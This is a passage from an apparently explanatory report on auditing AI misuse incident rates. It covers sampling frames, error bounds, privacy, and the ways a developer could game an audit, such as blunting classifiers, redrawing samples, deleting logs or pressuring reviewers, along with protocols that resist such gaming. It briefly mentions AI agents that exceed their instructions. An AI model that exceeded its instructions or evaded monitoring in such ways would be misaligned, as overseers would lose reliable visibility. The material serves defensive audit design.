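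None of these remedies corrects errors made by the expert whose label is final. If that expert reads the definition too narrowly, Chew and Williams' estimate will be too low by the same amount. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead of relying on one authoritative label, but any such method needs assumptions about how the measurements' errors are related. When experts disagree on principle, as Jafari's psychiatrists did, it would be more informative to publish the rate under both a strict and a broad reading.

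### Traffic outside the sampling frame

A random sample represents only the conversations the developer could have selected for it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to study how often the company's models misbehave in real use. They warned that their estimates best represent a "filtered slice" of the traffic. The main analysis left out several kinds of use, each of which could affect an incident rate.

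| Excluded traffic | What an incident rate could miss |
|---|---|
| Users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models | People who opted out because they planned misuse |
| Temporary Chats | Conversations that users wanted to leave no trace |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Misuse by employees of client companies |
| The API, through which other software uses the models | Automated fraud or hacking on a large scale |
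| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Malware, and agents that exceed their instructions |
| Conversations with file attachments | Abusive images, stolen documents, hidden instructions |
| OpenAI's own staff | Incidents during internal use |

These exclusions made sense for the researchers' purpose, and they don't mean that OpenAI has no record of the traffic. The researchers excluded attachments because of technical limits in their software. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, replies and the classifiers' output. But if a developer waits until the end of a quarter to draw its sample, two-thirds of such logs will have expired. It should sample every week or every day, before the conversations disappear. Conversations also disappear when users delete them, and a fraudster has more reason than most people to do so.

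Some business customers have contracts that leave no text to sample. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company won't retain prompts or replies after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but reviewers can't find out afterwards whether its flags were right or what it missed.

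Misuse split over several accounts or chats can escape an audit even if the log is complete. If a fraud ring uses twelve accounts, each conversation may look harmless on its own. Anthropic notes that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. A developer can link accounts by payment details or network addresses and sample the linked groups, but this method needs more personal data and can't link accounts at different companies.

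### The worst case

Let u be the share of traffic that is missing from the log. If θ_log and θ_gap are the incident rates in the logged and missing traffic, the overall rate is

θ = (1 − u) × θ_log + u × θ_gap

A developer that assumes nothing about the missing traffic must allow for any θ_gap from 0 to 100%. The table shows the range of possible overall rates when the logged rate is known to be exactly 0.10%.

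| Traffic missing from the log | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.100% | 0.200% |
| 1% | 0.099% | 1.099% |
| 5% | 0.095% | 5.095% |
| 20% | 0.080% | 20.080% |

If 5% of traffic is missing from the logs, the upper bound on the incident rate is above 5%, about 50 times the logged rate, because every missing conversation could be an incident. Reviewing more logged conversations cannot lower the bound below 5%. Even a gap of one conversation in 1,000 doubles the upper bound, because the gap is as large as the logged incident rate.

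A developer can reasonably assume less than the worst case, in which every unlogged conversation is an incident, provided it states the assumption. If incidents are at most ten times as common in the missing 5% of conversations as in the log, the overall rate is at most 0.145%. If they are at most 50 times as common, the overall rate is at most 0.345%. Hospitals and banks with zero-retention contracts may well have less misuse than the public, while people who choose temporary chats may have more, so one multiplier for all missing traffic would be hard to defend.

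Flags can narrow the range of possible incident rates if the classifier ran before the text was lost and the developer kept the number of flags. Suppose the classifier flagged 0.28% of the missing conversations and its recall on them was at least 40%. Even if every flag was correct, the incident rate among the missing conversations is at most 0.28% / 0.40 = 0.70%, and the overall rate is at most 0.13%. The recall figure is an assumption based on logged traffic, where the developer could measure it.

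The simplest honest option is to report a rate for logged conversations only, and the number of conversations in each excluded group. Developers usually have to count requests for billing or capacity planning, so they should be able to supply these numbers without keeping any text. A regulator can then calculate the worst case itself and see whether the excluded groups are growing, either because customers want more privacy or because the developer prefers a smaller log.

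### Sampling private conversations without keeping them

The privacy objections are serious, and they apply more strongly to a random audit than to a review of flagged conversations. In the running example, 9,990 of the 10,000 randomly drawn conversations are harmless, and some of those will be about illnesses, marriages or trade secrets. Williams and colleagues automatically removed information that could identify users before their analysis. This reduces the harm to users, but it can also remove details a reviewer needs. For example, a threat against a named neighbour may look like fiction once the name and address are gone.

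When Anthropic launched its most capable models, the Mythos class, it required that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could look for patterns of misuse. It dropped the requirement less than three months later, after pushback from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A regulator that demanded complete central logs would meet the same resistance, and a large store of private conversations would also attract thieves.

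Both companies are developing ways to monitor such traffic without holding it themselves. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from fall 2026, let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Both systems are meant to detect misuse, and the signal is another flag, with its own false alarms and misses. But a developer could adapt either design to an audit.

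If the data is stored in the customer's cloud, an independent auditor could draw a random sample of conversations, review them there and send back only the number reviewed and the number of incidents found. The customer shouldn't choose or label the conversations, since it may not want its supplier to learn that its employees misused the model. If nobody is allowed to store the text, an AI labeller could judge a random sample during processing and release only the totals. However, no person could check those labels, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would again nearly double the result.

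A third possibility is to ask randomly chosen users for permission to review a conversation, but people with something to hide will refuse more often than others. WildChat has a similar weakness because it contains only chats from people who agreed to publish them in return for free access. Williams and colleagues found it a less accurate guide to current behaviour than recent ChatGPT traffic.

Reviewing 1,000 random conversations from the missing 5% can lower the upper bound on the overall incident rate far more than reviewing another 100,000 logged conversations could. If reviewers find no incidents in the 1,000, the 95% upper limit for the missing traffic is 0.30%. With the logged rate still at 0.10%, the upper bound on the overall rate then falls from 5.1% to 0.11%. If they find one incident, the overall bound is 0.12%.

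Deleting the text right after review would protect users best, but it would also prevent anyone from checking the labels. The developer could have a second reviewer read every positive and a random selection of the negatives before the deletion deadline, then keep only the labels and selection probabilities. An auditor could later recompute the rate from these records but would have to trust both reviewers about what the conversations contained.

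## When the developer chooses the flags, the sample or the definition

A developer usually writes the definition of an incident, trains the classifier, keeps the log and pays the reviewers, and it would rather report a low rate than a high one. Some of its choices can't bias the estimate, whatever its motives, but others can make a 95% bound fail four times in ten. For the classifier, the formula and the definition, the risk depends on whether the developer chose them before or after it saw the labels.

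### A classifier chosen to miss incidents

Suppose the developer in the running example retunes its classifier to flag only blatant misuse. Recall falls from 80% to 40%, and the false flags disappear. Staff now confirm 4,000 incidents a quarter instead of 8,000, and a regulator who sees only confirmed incidents will think misuse has halved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that the same bias works in the other direction, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

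The audit corrects for this because the incidents that the classifier no longer flags are still in the log as unflagged conversations. A random sample of 8,000 unflagged conversations now contains 4.8 missed incidents on average instead of 1.6, and the estimate still averages 10,000 incidents. The developer's motive doesn't change that average, as long as the developer finalized the classifier before anyone drew the sample.

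The table compares the two classifiers when staff read every flag and reviewers label 8,000 random unflagged conversations. The last two rows use exact one-sided 95% limits.

| | Original classifier | Blunted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Incidents confirmed from flags | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Average estimate | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Typical margin (points) | ±0.031 | ±0.054 |
| Chance of proving that the rate is above 0.07% | 100% | 35% |
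| Chance of proving that the rate is below 0.16% | 78% | 48% |

The developer can benefit from the wider margin. Suppose the law permits a rate of 0.07%, and the regulator may fine the developer only if the lower bound is above that. With the original classifier, the 8,000 confirmed incidents are enough to prove a violation. With the blunted classifier, the reviewers must also find at least six missed incidents in the audit, which happens 35% of the time, so the developer escapes the fine in about two quarters out of three.

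Judging the developer by its upper bound reverses the incentive. If it has to show that its rate is below 0.16%, blunting the classifier cuts its chance of success from 78% to 48%. The bound itself rises fairly little, though, from an average of 0.150% with the original classifier to 0.167% with the blunted one. A regulator that has to use the lower bound for fines can still use the upper bound for milder measures, such as requiring more reviews in the next quarter.

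A developer can also run its classifier on only part of the traffic. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI agents, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two cases the company reported. Partial coverage does not bias an audit either, as long as reviewers can sample the unscored conversations like any other unflagged conversation.

The classifier is more dangerous when its scores also decide which conversations reviewers read. A developer could score its 2,000 missed incidents so low that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection. The estimate would still be unbiased, but only because rare estimates of 1% or more would offset estimates of about 0.08% in the other 98% of quarters. The developer could easily publish low figures for years before getting a high one. An outsider should therefore set the minimum selection probability.

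### Choices made after seeing the labels

A team that tries several classifiers on the audited labels and in good faith keeps the most accurate one tends to report too high a rate. A developer that wants a low rate would instead keep the one with the most false flags in the sample, because the full correction subtracts them. Suppose ten classifiers are equally good and each averages 20 false flags in a simple random sample of 10,000. The one with the most will have about 27, and by choosing it the developer can report a rate of 0.03% instead of 0.10%.

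The developer can do something similar with a single classifier by waiting until it sees the results to choose among the four formulas compared earlier. With 26 false flags in the sample, labels alone give 0.100% and Rogan–Gladen gives 0.025%, so the developer can report the Rogan–Gladen estimate and cite the 1978 paper to justify it. With 14 false flags, the order reverses, and the developer can report the estimate from labels alone and say that it prefers to rely on human labels. Each formula is reasonable on its own, but always reporting the lowest estimate biases the result downwards.

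The developer has even more room to influence the estimate through its choice of definition. Suppose reviewers find two missed incidents among 8,000 unflagged conversations, both romance scams. The developer then decides that romance scams are a matter for dating sites and that its definition of AI misuse never covered them. Under that reading, the audit has found no missed incidents, so the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged conversations that are incidents falls from 0.079% to 0.037%.

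A definition that excluded romance scams from the start might be a bad one, but the bound would still be valid for that definition, and anyone could read it and object. A developer that chooses its exclusions after the review can exclude whatever the reviewers found. If it excludes up to two real incidents after each review, a 95% upper limit on missed incidents may hold only 58% of the time.

Using a legal definition doesn't solve the problem of what to count. *Deviant Machines* finds that nearly all the incidents it examines appear to fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident, though it leaves a proper legal analysis to others. A developer that applied that definition to its logs could report a rate close to zero with a valid bound.

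The crudest way to lower the bound is to draw the sample again. In the running example, a sample of 8,000 unflagged conversations contains no missed incidents about 20% of the time, so a developer needs five attempts on average to get such a sample. It then only needs an excuse for discarding the others, such as a software fault or too few conversations in French. The table shows the effect of reporting the lowest bound from several independent samples, at true rates where the bound from a single sample has exactly its stated coverage.

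| Samples drawn | A 97.5% upper bound holds | A 95% upper bound holds | At least one sample has no missed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 95% | 20% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 36% |
| 5 | 88% | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 78% | 60% | 89% |

In the running example, the upper bound would still hold, because even a clean sample gives 0.126%, which is above the true rate of 0.10%. But the developer would nearly always report an estimate of 0.08%, which is too low.

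### Changing the log or the reviewers

Gaps in a log can have innocent causes, but a developer can also create them deliberately. In the earlier example, the 100,000 borderline conversations that scored just below the threshold contained 1,500 of the 2,000 missed incidents. If the developer deletes those conversations before the sample is drawn, the log shrinks by only 1%, but its incident rate falls to 0.086%. Even an audit of every remaining conversation would find a rate of 0.086%.

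A developer can also lower the rate by adding conversations. Two million automated test chats about the weather would reduce it from 0.10% to 0.083% without changing what any user did.

Influencing the reviewers may take less effort than either. The developer could tell them to mark doubtful cases as harmless, or expect them to finish a conversation every minute. If their recall halves, the estimate halves too, and its margin of error shrinks. Reviewers who can see the flags may also be inclined to agree with them, which would especially hide incidents that the flags missed. In the audit of 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged conversations, each incident found in the unflagged sample represents 1,247 conversations, so a developer that persuades a reviewer to relabel one of them as harmless lowers the estimate by that many incidents.

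### Better behaviour where the regulator looks

An example from advertising comes from a Reuters investigation, carried by Carrier Management (2025), that drew on internal Meta documents about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram in Japan. Meta had learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library as a simple test of how well it dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names used in these searches, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. A memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Meta later added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

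Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library. That may well be true, and the regulators' searches may have been accurate for the keywords they used. But because a keyword search is not a random sample, regulators could learn little from the results about scam ads that used other words. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that on 3 December the EU's top regulator told Meta to change its approach or risk a large fine.

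An AI developer that knows its auditor will sample only March could make its model refuse more requests that month. If the incident rate is 0.13% in January and February and 0.04% in March, the quarterly average is 0.10%, but the auditor will find 0.04%, which is correct for March but too low for the whole quarter.

### A benchmark of strategic reporting

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports to an auditor again and again. A run lasts 12 rounds, like six years of half-yearly reports. In each round there is a true score between 0 and 1, where a higher score looks better for the company. The company reports a score and the number of records behind it, n. The auditor commits to a policy first, the company then commits to a strategy, and neither can change its plan during the run. In the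 rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true score and objects if

|reported score − true score| > 1.96 × √(reported score × (1 − reported score) / n)

The benchmark has five reporting strategies, most of which resemble something an AI developer could do with an incident rate.

| Strategy | What the company does | Equivalent for an incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the score from two rounds earlier | Publishing an old rate as if it were current |
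| Drift | Adds 5 percentage points in every round | Understating the rate every quarter |
| Cherry-pick | Computes five versions of the score and reports the best | Choosing the definition or formula last |
| Attrition | When the true score is below 40%, uses 100 records instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points | Shrinking the audit after a bad quarter |
| OffAuditDrift | Reports honestly in rounds it knows the auditor will check, and adds 5 points in the others | Understating the rate in quarters without an audit |

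The researchers test five audit policies against these. The auditor checks one round under *one-shot*, every third round under *periodic*, and four randomly chosen rounds under *scheduled-random*. Under *minimum sample*, the auditor follows the periodic schedule and also objects to any report with fewer than 500 records. Under *escalation*, the auditor checks two rounds and, after finding a gap of more than 4 points, checks every later round. In the main tests, the company knows the schedule, even the random one.

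The next table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor objected, over 30 runs. Runs in which it never objected count as 12 rounds. The attrition row comes from runs with a lower starting score, so that the company used the strategy in every round.

| Strategy | One-shot | Periodic | Scheduled-random | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
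| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| OffAuditDrift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Burnat and Davidson explain the failures with a short lemma. When the reported score is near 0.5, the auditor notices gaps above 3.1 points if the report uses 1,000 records, but only gaps above 9.8 points if it uses 100. If the auditor follows a fixed schedule and applies only this rule, the company can always get away with a 5-point lie. It can lie in any round the auditor skips (a *coverage failure*) or, if the auditor checks every round, use only 100 records each time so that the lie goes unnoticed (a *granularity failure*).

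More frequent audits can't replace a minimum sample. Under attrition, the 5-point gap triggered the escalation policy, and the auditor began to check every round. But the gap never exceeded the margin of error, so the auditor never had grounds to object. With at least 500 records, the margin would have been at most 4.4 points, and the auditor could have detected the lie.

Keeping the auditor's random schedule private dealt with the other failure. A company that lied in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guessed the schedule and lied only in the rounds it thought were safe was also caught in every run, after 2.1 rounds on average.

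Frequent checks also produce false accusations. An honest company whose scores contained ordinary sampling noise faced at least one objection in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs with four audits. Raising the threshold to allow for the number of audits lowered this to 6.5% or less, but under the periodic policy, cherry-picking then took 4.2 rounds to detect instead of 2.7. The minimum sample size also rejects reports from small, honest companies.

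The granularity failure can also occur with incident rates. Suppose the true rate is 0.10% and a developer reports 0.05%. With 10,000 reviews, the benchmark's threshold is 0.044 percentage points, so its rule would detect the 0.05-point difference. With 1,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.139 points, and the false report would pass. However, the rule doesn't carry over well to rare incidents, because its textbook formula is unreliable for rates so much closer to zero than the benchmark's scores.

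A more important difference is that the simulated auditor knows the true score in every round it checks. Nobody knows the true incident rate, and the audited sample is the only way to estimate it. The benchmark also has no penalties or profits, and the researchers chose its settings so that each trick would have a chance to work. A regulator can't use it to estimate how often companies actually do these things.

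A developer can also respond to an audit by changing what it fixes. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that divides its safety work among several kinds of harm, knowing how closely the auditor watches each. In an example with three equal harms, 84% of each remains when the auditor watches them equally. When the auditor concentrates on one, 69% of that harm remains and 95% of each of the other two. Total harm can still fall if the closely watched harm is the most serious, as it is in the paper's example. A developer that has to publish a rate for fraud but not for harassment would have the same reason to neglect harassment.

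### What manipulation-proof audits can and cannot lend

Most research on dishonest companies concerns audits of a model's answers. For instance, an auditor sends questions to a lending model and checks whether it approves men and women equally often. The company may recognise the questions and give the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) suggest that the auditor collect its own labelled examples and check whether the model's answers are plausible as well as fair. They prove that this fails if the company knows the examples, because it can then choose answers that pass both tests. Planted incidents used to test a reviewer's recall have the same weakness. If the reviewers or the developer know which conversations are planted, they can label those correctly and be as lenient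 as they like with the rest.

The company can also change its model after the audit, which is a harder problem. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume the company can switch to any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They call an audit manipulation-proof if no such switch can change the quantity of interest by much. For models flexible enough to fit any set of answers, they prove that no way of choosing the questions does better than random sampling. But random sampling also performs poorly. If the auditor has tested 10% of all possible inputs in each group, the difference between the groups can still lie anywhere in a range 1.8 wide, where the widest possible range is 2.

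Logs are easier to audit in this respect because the conversations have already happened. If the developer can't alter the log after learning which conversations the auditor will read, a random sample is good evidence about the conversations nobody reads. But the estimate applies only to the period the log covers, and the developer can change its model afterward.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that gives audits of models a similar advantage. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions, split equally between two groups, a company can hide a one-percentage-point difference between them by changing two answers. Under this protocol, the company first answers a much larger set of questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset using private information retrieval,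 a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor has read. To pass reliably, the company has to falsify answers throughout the larger set.

The auditor also includes a few questions to which it already knows the model's true answer, called *canaries*. If the company falsifies m of n answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability q, the chance that k canaries expose it is

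1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

In a test on a dataset about criminal reoffending, the protocol meant the company had to change 156 answers instead of 39 to hide half of a racial disparity, and the chance that 50 canaries would expose the changes rose from 68% to 90%. In a test on hate speech in different languages, it raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the company needed to change few answers with or without the protocol. The protocol also depends on a larger set that resembles the model's real use.

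Canaries could help with logs as well. An outsider could use ordinary accounts to hold conversations that meet the definition of misuse, then check whether they appear in the log with their text intact. If the developer deletes 15% of incidents, 20 canaries would have a 96% chance of revealing it. If the developer recognised half of them as tests and left those in the log, the chance would fall to 79%. The outsider would need the regulator's permission, and the developer would have to subtract the canaries before calculating the rate.

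### A protocol for committing first and drawing afterwards

These results and the weaknesses above suggest a procedure in which the developer makes its choices before it can know how they will affect the estimate.

1. Before the quarter begins, the developer files its definition of an incident, the unit it counts, the classifier version and threshold, the strata, the number of reviews in each, and the formulas for the estimate and the bound.
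2. Every day, the developer computes a *hash* of each conversation together with its flag. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The developer sends the auditor the list of hashes, the stratum of each conversation and the day's totals.
3. Each week, after the lists have arrived, an outsider draws a random number in public. Published code turns this number, the *seed*, into a list of conversations to review.
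4. The developer hands over those conversations, and the auditor checks them against the hashes. In the upper bound, a missing or altered conversation counts as an incident.
5. Reviewers whom the developer neither hires nor pays directly label the conversations without seeing the flags. The auditor mixes in planted incidents and has a second reviewer reread some of the labels.
6. The auditor publishes the estimate, the bound and the number of reviews, whatever they turn out to be.

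The order of the first three steps prevents most tricks with labels and samples. Once the developer has named a formula, it can't switch to whichever of the four gives the lowest estimate, and it can't delete an inconvenient conversation from the sample without leaving an unmatched hash. The seed must come last because a developer that knew it could predict which conversations the reviewers would read and arrange the list in its favor before committing to it.

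Counting missing conversations as incidents gives the developer a strong reason to keep complete records. If eight of the 8,000 unflagged conversations are missing and reviewers find no incidents in the rest, the upper limit rises from 0.037% to 0.18%. The rule would be unfair to a developer whose users had legitimately deleted their chats, which is one reason to draw the sample every week instead of once a quarter.

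Sampling every week also avoids the coverage failure, because the developer has no unaudited period in which to behave differently. If the regulator can check only some weeks, it should choose them at random and reveal its choice only after the quarter ends. It can send the developer a hash of the schedule beforehand, so it can later prove that it did not pick the worst weeks on purpose.

The minimum sample should depend on the miss rate that the regulator wants to rule out, and ruling out even 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews. A small company could combine several quarters to reach the minimum, though the figure would be less current. Or it could report the wide bound from its small sample, as long as the regulator doesn't treat the width as evidence of misuse.

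### How election audits do it

Election officials have used much of this procedure for years. A *risk-limiting audit* compares a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. If the reported winner is wrong, the chance that the audit will miss the error has a known upper limit. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) says officials must report the subtotals before anyone selects which batches to count by hand, so that the hand count can be checked against them.

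*SOBA* (2011), a proposal for audits that the public can observe, adds that officials should select the seed only once and publish the code, so that observers can repeat the draw. Colorado generated its seed by rolling 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, according to the Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require counties that practise the audit to hash and upload their vote records and *ballot manifest*, which lists how many ballots each batch contains. A developer could copy all of this at almost no cost.

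In an election audit, the sampling frame is the ballot manifest, which records the size of each batch of ballots, and the audit is just as sensitive to errors in it. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) warn in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that errors in the batch sizes about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the audit. Counting every ballot by hand to prevent this can take longer than the audit itself. They propose that officials first get a rough but trustworthy count, for example by weighing the ballots, use it to catch large errors in the voting machines' totals, and then count a few random batches exactly. In their model of a California election with a 3% margin, this made one kind of audit about 438 times faster.

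A similar check might work for logs. The auditor could pick random hours and compare the developer's totals with billing records or with counts from the company that hosts the developer's servers. But the check would have to be very precise, because even a gap of 0.1% matters when incidents are this rare.

Election audits have two advantages over log audits. The sample can be much smaller, because the audit checks who won rather than estimating how often something rare occurred. For a 1% margin in Connecticut, Fuller and colleagues cite a sample of around 1,200 ballots for an audit that compares individual ballots with the machine's records. And if the sample leaves doubt, officials can count every ballot. Nobody can read all 10,000,000 conversations, so an inconclusive log audit has to end with a wide bound.

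### What the protocol still cannot detect

A hash proves that the developer hasn't changed a record since sending the hash, but not that the record was true when the hash was computed. A developer that drops conversations or edits the model's replies before computing the hashes will pass every later check.

Paper ballots reduce this problem because voters can check them before casting them. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists this check among the assumptions of such audits, along with the requirement that nobody alters the ballots afterwards. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) recommends a separate *compliance audit* of physical security, chain-of-custody records and ballot accounting to establish whether the paper trail is trustworthy. An auditor could similarly inspect a developer's logging software. A developer could also let users check that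 their own chats are on the committed list, but a scammer, who is best placed to notice that their own conversation is missing, has no reason to report it. Canaries can help detect some missing incidents, provided that the developer treats them like real misuse. If the developer deletes only subtle incidents and the canaries are blatant, every canary will be in the log even though real incidents are missing.

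Independent reviewers can still be too lenient, especially if they hope for another contract. Planted incidents may not reveal this leniency, because if the developer and the auditor both prefer a narrow reading of the definition, the planted incidents will fit that reading and the reviewers will get high scores.

The protocol also can't stop a developer from moving misuse to places the audit doesn't cover. When Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, Meta's tests found fewer fraudulent ads there, but its systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. An AI developer could tighten the safeguards on its audited chatbot and leave them loose on a service whose logs it doesn't keep. The audited rate would fall, and its error bounds would still be valid.

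## When incidents change over time

An error bound covers only the period from which reviewers drew their sample. Doing 10,000 reviews at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours, so a developer will be tempted to audit once and apply the same correction to later quarters. Whether the correction still works depends on what has changed since the audit.

### Reusing last quarter's correction

Suppose the first audit in the running example measured everything exactly. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, and its flag rate is 0.18 percentage points above the true rate of 0.10%. The next quarter also has 10,000,000 conversations, but nobody labels any of them.

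If incidents simply double to 20,000, the flag rate rises from 0.28% to 0.36%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with the old recall and false positive rate, gives the new incident rate exactly, 0.20%. The full correction subtracts the old 0.18 percentage points and gives 0.18%, which is too low because the classifier now misses 4,000 incidents instead of 2,000.

The mix of harmless conversations might change instead. Suppose a tenth of them are about computer security, where the false positive rate is 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for the rest. If a new coding product doubles the share of security conversations, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The number of incidents hasn't changed, but both methods' estimates are at least twice the true rate.

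The most worrying case is a new kind of incident. Suppose 5,000 new incidents appear alongside the 10,000 old ones, and the classifier flags only 10% of the new ones. The true rate is now 0.15%, but the flag rate rises only from 0.280% to 0.285%, and both methods give estimates of about 0.105%.

| Change since the audit | True rate | Old Rogan–Gladen | Old full correction | Old best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
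| Incidents double | 0.20% | 0.200% | 0.180% | 0.123% |
| More security conversations | 0.10% | 0.225% | 0.200% | 0.129% |
| New kind of incident | 0.15% | 0.106% | 0.105% | 0.101% |

Each column relies on a different assumption. Rogan–Gladen assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same. They will if incidents and harmless conversations each look the way they did before and only their proportions change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) sets out this condition, known as *label shift*. The full correction assumes that the classifier's average error stays the same, but that error depends on how common incidents are. The best weight assumes that the share of incidents stays the same among flagged conversations and among unflagged ones.

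The best weight gives the narrowest interval within a quarter but is the slowest to register a change, because it relies mostly on the labels, which here are a quarter old. When incidents double, the estimate reflects only 23% of the increase. This is also the percentage by which the flags reduce the number of labels needed within a quarter. Fiedler shows that if the labels come from a different population, only the Rogan–Gladen weight avoids bias.

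A false positive rate can change even if the classifier stays the same. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with three classes, A, B and C, in which the classifier wrongly labels a quarter of C items, but no B items, as A. Half of all items are A throughout. When C grows from half of the remaining items to three-quarters, the false positive rate for A rises from 12.5% to 18.75%.

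If the developer knows which conversations are about security, it can update the old correction by computing the average error separately for security and other conversations, then weighting each average by that group's new share of conversations. This works if the errors within each topic haven't changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a population drawn from census data, with women four times as likely as men to be selected. Their interval for the relationship between age and income contained the true value.

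They also used labels from 2013 to count plankton in underwater images from 2014. The main change between the two years was how common plankton were relative to debris. A method based on the label-shift assumption gave an interval that contained the count from hand labels, while an interval from the classifier's raw output did not. The assumption may not hold for fraud, because fraudsters change how their activity looks to get past a classifier.

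The flags alone can't show which change has occurred. A developer would see about 35,960 flags whether incidents doubled or the false positive rate rose from 0.20% to 0.28% while incidents stayed the same. The new kind of incident adds fewer than 500 flags to 27,980, an increase few people would notice.

### A new sample every period

A new random sample fixes all three problems, because the proof that the debiased estimate is unbiased doesn't depend on any comparison between quarters. If reviewers label a random sample of this quarter's log, the estimate is right on average for this quarter, even if the incidents or the classifier have changed. The bounds also hold, as long as the developer computes them with a method suited to rare incidents.

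But the guarantee applies only to the average rate over the period. If all 5,000 new incidents occur in the last month, the rate is 0.10% in each of the first two months and 0.25% in the third. An audit of the whole quarter gives an estimate of 0.15%, and a regulator who reads that as the current rate will badly underestimate it.

Shorter periods would show the rise sooner, but each would have few labels. Spread over 13 weeks, the audit of 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged conversations has about 154 flagged and 615 unflagged reviews a week. If reviewers find no missed incidents in a week, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged conversations that are incidents is 0.49%, compared with 0.037% if they find none all quarter. The developer can still draw the sample weekly and combine the weeks into a quarterly figure, weighting each week by its traffic.

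Even in a full quarterly audit, the number of incidents found might not reveal the new kind. The classifier now misses 6,500 incidents instead of 2,000, so reviewers can expect to find about 5.2 in 8,000 unflagged conversations instead of 1.6. If the developer treats five or more as a warning, it will get a warning about 60% of the time after this change and about 2% of the time if nothing has changed.

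Reading the conversations is a much better way to notice a new kind of incident. There is a 97% chance that the 8,000 include at least one unflagged example. One example isn't enough to estimate a rate, but an alert reviewer may recognise it as new, and staff can then search the log for more. The developer should therefore ask reviewers to describe each missed incident, not just label it.

### What stale labels do to an estimate

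Fiedler's work on AI judges shows how badly a reused correction can fail. When comparing two language models, he also tried measuring the judge's accuracy once and using the result for both, which saves half the labels. The two models correspond to two quarters of logs here. On the biology questions, Rogan–Gladen with shared labels estimated that the better model was 33 percentage points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind), when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

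Fiedler measures the judge's quality as recall minus the false positive rate, which was about 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this number, so it magnifies any mismatch when the judge is poor. In one set of his simulations, where the judge's quality was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the comparison using the judge's raw verdicts.

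He recommends checking whether the judge's quality is the same for both models before sharing labels, but the shared correction can be wrong even when the check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in the judge's quality included zero, and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put one of them 3 to 16 points behind the other.

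The classifier in the running example has a quality of about 0.8, so the magnification is only 1.25, but incidents are so rare that even a small error can distort the estimate. If the false positive rate rises from 0.20% to 0.22%, the reused formula adds 0.025 percentage points to the estimate, a quarter of the true rate. To rule out a rise that small, the developer would need so many new labels that it might as well use them for a new correction.

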